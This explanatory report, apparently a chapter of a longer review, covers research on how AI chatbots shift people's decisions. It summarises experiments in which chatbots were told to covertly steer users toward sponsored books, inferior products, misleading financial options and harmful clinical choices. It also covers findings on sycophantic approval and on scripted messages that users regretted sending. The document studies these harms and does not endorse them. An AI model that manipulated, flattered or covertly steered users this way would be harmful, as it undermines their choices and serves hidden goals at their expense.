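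### A worked example

A trial could recruit 400 people who, like Ruth, plan to keep their old laptops. Half would talk to a retailer's chatbot about their slow laptops, and half would talk to a chatbot about their hobbies. The researchers would then count how many people in each group now plan to buy a new laptop.

| Group | Switched to buying | Did not switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the laptop | 70 | 130 | 200 |
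| Control | 30 | 170 | 200 |

In the chat group 35% switched, compared with 15% in the control group. The effect is the difference, 20 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the chat group would have attributed all 70 switches to the chatbot. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval, a standard allowance for chance, runs from about 12 to 28 points.

Researchers often report an odds ratio instead, as in the finance experiment. The odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not, which gives 70/130, or about 0.54, in the chat group and 30/170, or about 0.18, in the control group. The odds ratio is (70 × 170)/(130 × 30), or about 3.05. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People in the chat group were about 2.3 times as likely to switch (35% versus 15%), even though the odds ratio is about 3. The same odds ratio can also describe effects of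 very different sizes. If 1% of the control group had switched, a ratio of 3.05 would mean that about 3% of the chat group did, a difference of two percentage points rather than 20.

The table also gives an estimate of how many switches the chat caused. Because the groups were alike at the start, about 30 people in the chat group would have switched anyway. If the chat deterred nobody, it accounts for the other 40 of the 70 switches, or about 57%. If it talked ten people out of a purchase they would otherwise have decided on, only 20 of the 70 would have switched anyway, and the chat would account for the other 50, or 71%. So 57% is the lowest share consistent with these figures, setting chance aside. The table doesn't show whether Ruth was one of the people who switched because of the chat.

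The 20 points apply to people who have the conversation, and in ordinary use many never would. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied attitudes to a universal basic income. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group who had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Although the researchers tried to create openings, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Persuasion is easier with a retailer's chatbot, because customers have come to talk about laptops.

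### Which changes are objectionable?

The trial would show the same 20-point effect whether the chatbot had frightened people with invented dangers or correctly told them that their laptops no longer received security updates. Deciding whether anyone has grounds for complaint requires another test, and there are three obvious candidates.

One question is whether the change serves someone else's goal. If the retailer has too many £900 laptops in stock and its chatbot recommends them to everyone, Ruth has reason to be suspicious. An experimenter can test for this by choosing the chatbot's goal at random. Rahman and colleagues fixed the AI's preferred ranking of the stocks before it met the participant, so people who moved towards that ranking weren't following a recommendation chosen for their needs. But most honest sales serve the seller's goal as well as the buyer's. Influence can also be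 objectionable when it serves only the person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who describes an operation by its 90% survival rate, rather than its 10% fatality rate, to nudge the patient towards the choice the surgeon thinks best. Whether that is manipulation is disputed, but the surgeon's good motives aren't enough to rule it out.

Another test is whether the change came through reasons the person could examine. This rules out the invented dangers and allows the facts about security updates. The test is harder to apply when a chatbot gives Ruth five true reasons to buy but leaves out the £40 repair. She can examine every reason she receives, but according to the encyclopedia, selecting accurate information might itself be manipulative. In a trial, researchers could measure the effect of the omission by telling half the switchers about the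 repair and counting how many go back to their old plan.

A change is also not suspect just because it came without new reasons. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the prompt to supply information about the issue was the least effective at gaining signatures, while a prompt to help people plan when and how to act was among the most effective. In an exploratory analysis, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Some of them may only have needed help to do what they already had reason to do, much as Ruth might need help writing the message to her sister.

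The third test is whether the person endorses the change once they know everything, including the chatbot's instructions and what it left out. The test respects Ruth's judgement and works well against hidden influence. If she learns about the repair and still wants the new laptop, the omission seems to matter less. The test works less well against open pressure, because Ruth already knows that the chatbot made her feel guilty about her sister, and telling her adds little.

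Her endorsement may also result from the influence. If the chatbot persuaded her that a fast computer matters more than finishing by June, she will approve of the purchase because it fits that new priority. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to shape preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, but the research they review shows why this is hard to check. After choosing, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They are also more likely to persist if they have already spent money. People's opinions of the adviser aren't a reliable sign of influence either. In Rahman and colleagues' study, personalised arguments swayed participants without any detectable change in how trustworthy or correct they found the AI, although they did report feeling more influenced. In Maier and colleagues' experiment,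 the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was.

Researchers could instead ask Ruth in January, before the chatbot has affected her. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses "preference-change preferences", people's preferences about how their own preferences may change. Ruth might say that a chatbot may correct her arithmetic but may not play on her fears. Her earlier self could be wrong too. In January she hadn't compared the interest on her card with the interest on her savings, and she might have ruled out the advice that would get her out of debt a month early.

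A trial can at least estimate how much of the endorsement comes from the conversation. Before anyone spends money, the researchers would give both groups the same full account of the laptops, the repair and the retailer's instructions, then ask everyone to choose again. Suppose 60 of the 200 people in the chat group still want to buy, against 32 of the 200 in the control group. Both groups began with the same plan and now have the same information, so the remaining 14-point difference is an effect of the conversation that full disclosure did not remove. That effect might be lingering pressure, or it might be understanding, if talking the problem through taught people something the written account did not.

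## How far can a chatbot move decisions when told to steer?

A retailer that wants Ruth to buy the £900 laptop can add an instruction to promote it to its chatbot's standing instructions. Several research teams have given chatbots similar instructions and measured how many people chose what the chatbot promoted. The results range from no detectable change to a shift in nearly half of all decisions, depending on the kind of decision and what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

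### Selling people a particular book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked one in five of the books they saw as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

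One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time and showed its sponsored suggestions first. In one of these four groups, the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups was also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw those products labeled "Sponsored". In another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

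| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books 4.4 points more often with a neutral chatbot than with a search page, a gap that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points. The five models showed no clear differences, so an operator could probably have got a similar result from any of them. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about 14 points more often than with the neutral chatbot.

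The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named products that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but about 80% of the products they named were sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the persuading chatbot, with no orders to hide its aim, used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost none of the others. It was also more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's tastes (by 65 percentage points), to make impressive claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm (43 points) and to cite the book's popularity (33 points). Outright false claims were rare. It attached caveats to the unsponsored books or dismissed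 them in a flat phrase. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Caveats about the other books were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored one, followed by the flat descriptions and then the appeals to personal taste. These are only associations, because the chatbot chose its own tactics, but they suggest that a sales chatbot does not need to praise its product extravagantly. It could describe the £900 laptop in some detail and mention the £40 repair only to say that old machines often develop another fault.

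### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no detectable difference between groups. The researchers had predicted that people who chose with a chatbot would be more likely to keep their book. They interpret the result as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had been talked into books they didn't want should have been more likely to take the money.

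The result counts against the idea that the chatbot pushed people into books they disliked. However, most people in every group preferred $1 to their book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few people can have wanted their book much. The offer also didn't show whether people preferred their book to the one they would have chosen otherwise. Similarly, Ruth might prefer her new laptop to £100 and still have been better off with the repair.

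The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose between the book and the dollar again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion and by 3.2 points in the group with the neutral chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. Since only about a third had kept their book in the first place, a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up. (Everyone who kept a book eventually received its price in cash because of a problem with delivery, but the researchers learned of this only after collecting the data.)

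### Decisions about money, health and public policy

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers a wider range of decisions. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants talked to a model under "explicit steering", meaning it had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those cues, and was told not to deceive people or invent information. The rest read one-sided cards, which in the finance experiment consisted of three praising one fund and three criticising the other.

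Participants in one experiment divided imaginary money between two funds, while participants in others considered a public policy or chose between two invented health supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer risks. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale they already leaned towards, and as flipped if the person crossed to the other side. They also recorded whether people would make a pledge, by signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser, and whether they would give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement.

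The table gives odds ratios compared with the cards, so 1 means the chatbot did no better than one-sided reading material. The first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for the hidden goal alone.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
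| Pledge | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The largest effects were on the imaginary investments. Among people who initially preferred the fund that the chatbot or cards opposed, 65% switched after explicit steering and 62% after talking to the model with only a hidden goal, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The effects on real money were smaller. In the two chatbot groups, 62% and 60% staked some of their bonus on their final strategy, compared with 52% of the card readers. That strategy could favour either fund, so this outcome partly measures how confident the conversation left them. In the policy experiments, about 40% of the chatbot groups would sign a petition for the chatbot's side, compared with 34% of card readers, but the difference in donations could be due to chance.

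The odds ratios show a large chatbot effect in finance and almost none in health, and much of that difference arises because the health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards. In finance, the cards strengthened 17% of beliefs and the explicitly steered chatbot strengthened 49%. In health, the cards strengthened 58% and the chatbot 59%. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have appealed to people more because they were presented as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

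One exception was in health, where the model with only a hidden goal strengthened 50% of beliefs, fewer than the cards did. Participants rated it 2.8 out of 5 for how knowledgeable it seemed, compared with 4.1 for its counterpart in finance, and found it repetitive. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the result shows that a dull chatbot is less persuasive than a good set of reviews, but it is weak evidence of how easily people can be steered on health.

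Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to make pledges and give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combined the chatbot groups with participants who read cards, so they don't show that the chatbot had more influence in India. The experiments there also used different policies, funds and bonuses. Still, results from British or American participants may not hold elsewhere.

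### Does it help to tell a model to manipulate?

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering contained at least one manipulative cue, according to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to label the replies). The figure was 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal, so a goal was enough to produce some manipulation without any request for it. Yet explicit steering was not detectably better than the hidden goal alone at changing people's beliefs about policy, or at getting them to sign or donate.

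In finance, explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs (49% against 42%), and in health it both strengthened and flipped more. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether cues caused these differences. Participants in the health conversations also found the explicitly steered model more knowledgeable and helpful, so it may have persuaded them that way rather than by frightening them.

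Sabour, Liu and colleagues found something similar in an experiment published in the journal PNAS in September 2026 and described in Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the experiment, 233 people made 699 decisions in imaginary situations. Some people imagined buying a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication or clothes, and others imagined coping with low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The inferior purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The inferior ways of coping included avoidance and self-blame.

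Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden target and earned 100 points for leading the user to one particular inferior option, 50 for either of the others and none for the best. A third had the same scoring and a list of established psychological tactics. Compared with the neutral adviser, the two steering advisers raised the odds that someone would prefer the inferior option five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions.

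The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, described this as people choosing poor options five to eight times more often. As with the odds ratio in the laptop trial, the share of people choosing poor options would increase by a smaller factor.

The list of tactics didn't reliably increase the effect, probably because a language model has already learned these tactics from its training text and can choose among them once it has a target, as the chatbots that sold books did. The researchers had also given both steering advisers the user's personality profile and told them to consider the user's vulnerabilities, so even the adviser without the list was prompted to look for weaknesses. The list may still have helped modestly. The estimated odds ratio for purchases was about 8 with the tactics and about 5 without them, and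 an experiment with 233 people spread over six groups could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

Between 76% and 87% of people found the steering advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser on purchases and 87.2% on emotional decisions. A few participants mentioned, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. A retailer that asked Ruth to rate her conversation would learn little about whether the adviser had helped her.

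### Separating the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice

Because the neutral adviser was meant to help, the difference between the choices people made with it and with the steering advisers may reflect harm from the bad advice, benefit from the good advice, or both. To separate these effects, an experiment also needs a group that gets no advice.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg compared good and bad chatbot advice with no advice, according to the University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). Their 3,700 participants set up an imaginary savings plan with one of two providers and earned more for better choices. Both providers tracked the same stock market index, but each charged less for one of two fees, so participants had to work out which was cheaper overall. Without advice, about 64% chose the cheaper provider, compared with 87% when a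 chatbot recommended it and 34% when a chatbot recommended the other one. Good advice therefore raised the share by 23 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 30. Comparing only the two chatbots would have shown a 53-point gap, but not how much of it came from each.

Financial literacy gave people only limited protection. Participants who invested larger amounts were generally more financially literate, and over 87% of them found the cheaper provider without help, but fewer than half did when the chatbot gave misleading advice. Participants chose how much to invest, so this comparison between large and small investors is less reliable than the main result.

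Experts were vulnerable too. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues had 225 doctors from 42 countries make decisions about anonymised intensive-care cases in their own field. Without knowing it, each doctor used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Under the harmful instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced doctors were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 doctors who made at least one harmful decision under those instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model, and only two of the 225 suspected systematic steering.

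This experiment had no group without AI, so the 47-point difference may again include some benefit from good advice. But doctors on their own would presumably not make harmful choices in half of such cases. The result also makes it hard to conclude from the DeepMind supplement experiment that chatbots can't influence health decisions.

### Why labels didn't protect people

The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. With groups of about 400, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a very slight rise, so labels may help a little. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment. Even with the labels and warning, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as people using the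 neutral chatbot.

Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot used nearly the same sales tactics with and without the labels, except that the labelled chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label appears beside the product the seller is promoting, but the tactics most closely associated with success were caveats and flat descriptions of the other books. If Ruth sees "Sponsored" beside the £900 laptop, she can give the praise for it less weight, but the label doesn't mark the comment about old machines developing another fault as part of the same sales effort.

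The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels without recognising the chatbot's arguments as promotion. They note that the labelled group was as likely as the others to give up a book after the debriefing, as if they had learned something new from it. The labelled group's detection score was also only 35.1%, even though the labels identified the sponsored books. That score is harder to interpret, because some participants may have decided that openly declared promotion didn't count as bias.

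Participants in the Bayreuth experiment had a financial reason to choose carefully. One of the chatbots was introduced as a bank's AI, and participants learned that the bank could profit from their choice, but this disclosure did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Someone who knows that the bank has an interest still doesn't know which provider is cheaper, and more than a third of people got that wrong without advice. Ignoring the bank's chatbot could also cost people money. Among people who invested smaller amounts, about 28% chose correctly without advice, and over 85% did with advice from the bank's AI.

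A warning about bias gives people a reason to check the advice but no way to check it. Giving them the missing comparison might help more, though neither experiment tested this. For example, they could see each provider's total fees, or the price of repairing the laptop beside the price of a new one.

### What carries over to real decisions

These experiments removed many of the ways people ordinarily check advice. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online. The DeepMind researchers invented the funds and supplements, and Sabour, Liu and colleagues used products with no names or brands. Ruth could read reviews of the laptop, ask her sister or wait a week. The effects are therefore probably larger than they would be for an expensive purchase that people research, although many people don't check even when they can. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health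 advice, only half of those who had the option to check the advice did so.

The decisions also had low stakes. Switching from one enjoyable novel to another is easy, and many participants were choosing between imaginary products. More importantly, they hadn't arrived with plans. The DeepMind participants had divided their imaginary money between the two funds only minutes before the chatbot argued with them. Ruth's rule against buying a laptop is part of a plan to clear a real debt, and she has promised her sister a holiday that depends on that plan. None of these experiments measures how often a chatbot could talk someone out of a commitment like that.

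Paid participants may also put less effort into a decision than people spending their own money. The book experiment took about 11 minutes, and many people probably accepted the first title that sounded good. But low effort can't be the whole explanation, because misleading advice also had large effects on the Bayreuth participants, who earned more by choosing well, and on doctors working in their own speciality.

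Steering could be more effective in real use. The book experiment picked its sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would choose products that suited the customer. Ruth might also trust a chatbot more after using it for months, but she would have more chances to notice that it kept recommending the same retailer. The experiment gave each participant only one session, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

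All these chatbots steered people because researchers had told them to. Newer models might refuse some of the instructions, since some of the more capable ones already decline openly manipulative tasks. But a request to recommend this week's offers looks like ordinary retail work, and all five models in the book experiment promoted the sponsored titles when asked. Experiments of this kind can't show how often real operators give such instructions.

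## How often does ordinary use redirect people's plans?

In ordinary use, Ruth asks the chatbot for help and it answers as its developer trained it to, without anyone instructing it to sell her a laptop. Her plans may still change, and records of real conversations give some idea of how often such changes go badly.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed almost 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. They looked for three kinds of harm:

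- Reality distortion leaves the user with a false belief. Suppose Ruth's sister hasn't replied to a message about the July holiday, and the chatbot confirms Ruth's guess that she is angry.
- Value judgement distortion replaces the user's own sense of what is right or important. Ruth might ask whether a good sister would cancel the holiday and adopt the answer as her own.
- Action distortion is a user acting, through reliance on an AI, in a way that does not fit the user's own values. Ruth might send her sister a cold message that the chatbot wrote and that she would never have written herself.

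A plan can change without any of these. If Ruth checks the interest rates and raises her card payment to £700 on the chatbot's advice, she is acting on her own values with better information. The study covers only harmful influence, so it can't show how often a conversation improves someone's plan.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use that power to harm the patient, but may not. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

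### How the researchers rated the conversations

In the analysis, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for computer code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the model checked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred.

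In the third stage, Opus described what the chatbot and the user had done in each conversation. Finally, software grouped similar descriptions and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

Asking a chatbot whether to send an email now or tomorrow counts as mild action distortion. Asking "what should I do?" about several significant decisions in one conversation is moderate, and handing over decisions across many areas of life is severe. The rules exclude most technical and academic work. A student who submits a science essay written by the chatbot scores "none", but submitting an ethics essay it wrote scores "mild" because the essay expresses moral views.

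To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because answering "mild" every time would come within one step of every rating except "severe". Action distortion was also harder for Opus to rate than most of the other scales. In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some distortion. The researchers therefore warn against treating their figures as precise.

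### How common were severe and actual distortions?

The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the rates of actual distortion from the paper.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

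The two figures for action distortion are almost equal, but not every severe case necessarily ended in regret, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in moderate cases, which were far more common. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, and about 270, or roughly one for every 50, showed signs that it had happened.

The true rate could be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a probable lower bound. But errors by the rating model could also make the figures too high. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those false alarms would account for more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers argue that false alarms must be uncommon, because otherwise they would have come across many while searching for real examples,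 but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this on.

The rates also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships, rather than 8%, and about 1.2% for business and finance.

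All these rates are per conversation. Actual action distortion doesn't occur at random, since some people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day and others only ask it for code. If it did, someone who started three conversations a day would experience it about once in five years. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they can't say what share of users it affects.

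### Messages that people regretted sending

The most common form of action distortion was a complete script. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users asked what to say, apparently sent the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction. Action distortion most commonly involved personal relationships, followed by careers, and money also came up often.

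Some users later told Claude that they regretted sending its messages to partners, former partners or relatives. The messages had led to arguments, rejection or blocking. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In these conversations, ready-made wording seems to have led people to say things they didn't mean, though it can also help people do what they already meant to do.

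Anthropic emphasises that Claude was not pushing these users in a particular direction. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. A search for threats or false urgency would therefore miss many of these conversations. But users can ask for a script without choosing its contents. For example, Ruth might ask for help with a message to her sister and the chatbot might write one that cancels the holiday, which she didn't ask it to do.

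People who treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it were more likely to show signs of actual distortion. The study can't establish whether attachment made people more open to influence, or whether people in difficulty were more likely both to become attached and to make decisions they regretted.

### Approval ratings and the trend over time

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers used more than 500,000 of them to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

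The cause of the rise is uncertain. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rate kept rising gradually over several months. People also discussed personal topics more often, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Better models could even have caused part of the increase, because if they made fewer mistakes, fewer ratings would be complaints about mistakes and other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the rated ones. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it harder to blame the rise on increasingly agreeable models.

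Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs of actual action distortion, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, presumably because those users still believed the chatbot.

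The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict people's ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from sets of different sizes. The model's scoring has more influence on which reply wins in larger sets, so if it tended to score distorting replies higher, they should have won more often as the sets grew.

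The share of distorting replies barely changed. The preference model didn't reward them as consistently as users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't penalize them either. The model used to identify distorting replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, so the test could have missed a modest preference. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, so the result doesn't show how often such replies occur in normal use.

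### How often do people follow personal advice?

Conversation records can't show what people would have done without the chatbot. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, described earlier, comes closer because it had a comparison group. In that trial, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who chatted about hobbies. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show what people would have done on their own either.

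The researchers tried eight versions of the advice-giving chatbot, varying whether its instructions stressed safety, asked for specific steps, or included the participant's personal details. Only the personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight points. The details came from questionnaires, and a chatbot that had talked to Ruth for months would know much more about her.

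People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. They had a language model rate the stakes of each conversation's main piece of advice by how serious its consequences were, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

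The researchers consider this a safety concern because people apparently don't become more cautious as the consequences grow. But following high-stakes advice is sensible when the advice is good. Someone with worrying symptoms should be more willing to act on "see a doctor this week" than on a suggestion to try a new breakfast. A separate model checked every reply for harmful advice, and the chatbot rewrote any it flagged. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore tested whether people follow mostly sound advice, and can't show whether they would reject dangerous advice.

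Some people who followed the advice may have already planned to do what it recommended. But people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that some did something they hadn't already planned. This is only a correlation, and surprise was a much weaker predictor than the intention to follow the advice that people stated right after the conversation.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but not two to three weeks later. By then, those who received personalised advice felt slightly better than those who received general advice, but no better than the hobby group. People who followed advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready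 to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect a plan by approving of it. Suppose Ruth snaps at her sister over the holiday and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. If it tells her she was only protecting her finances, she may not apologise.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots give this kind of approval. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but eleven leading models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

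The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set to either approve or disapprove. The approving version endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading models do by default.

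Approval made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones, a drop of about half a point on the seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. A letter written for researchers is closer to an action than a rating is, but it doesn't show that anyone made up with the other person.

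The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effect. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a human detectably changed their willingness to repair the conflict. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to use the same chatbot again.

As in some of the steering experiments, every group in this one received advice, so the 10% difference could come from the approval, the disapproval or both. The researchers considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval.

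### A decision that the advice didn't clearly change

In Maier and colleagues' experiment on giving part of a £97 lottery prize to charity, donations didn't clearly differ between people advised by ChatGPT, people advised by another person and people who received no advice. The experiment involved 572 people, about 150 of whom served as human advisers.

People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.6 less on average than people who received no advice. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from about £10 less, which is about a third of the usual donation, to £1 more. The researchers found weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice made no difference compared with no advice, and moderate evidence that it made no difference compared with human advice, though a small effect remains possible.

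People still rated ChatGPT as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with their 65, and approved of the person's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with their 47%. One objection to Cheng and colleagues is that Reddit readers are unusually argumentative and might make any chatbot look sycophantic. That objection doesn't apply to this comparison, because the human advisers were ordinary participants with almost the same instructions as ChatGPT.

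When the researchers asked ChatGPT the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations with participants, it named a sum about 64% of the time, and the average was £36.7. Human advisers who named a sum suggested almost the same amount, £35.9.

The researchers explain that human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, whereas ChatGPT came to resemble them by adapting to each person's point of view. If someone says they are thinking of giving £30, suggesting £35 fits the conversation much better than suggesting £97. Some of this adaptation may have been flattery, but people may also have said that money was tight, which a good adviser would take into account. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

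Testing a model on its own can therefore mislead researchers about how it will influence people. Someone who had seen only the 20 direct answers might have expected ChatGPT to press users to give everything away. Such tests can also make a model look less harmful than it is, since a model that condemns a cruel message in the abstract might approve of one that an upset user is about to send.

### Why the results differ

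The two trials measured different things, so a 75.6% rate of following advice in one is compatible with donations that barely moved in the other. Luettgau and colleagues relied on what people said they had done, and someone could truthfully report following the advice from a 20-minute conversation after taking one easy step. Maier and colleagues asked people to give up money, although they would lose it only if they won the lottery. If Ruth's chatbot told her to review her budget and raise her card payment, she could glance at her budget, keep the payment at £500, and still say she had followed the advice.

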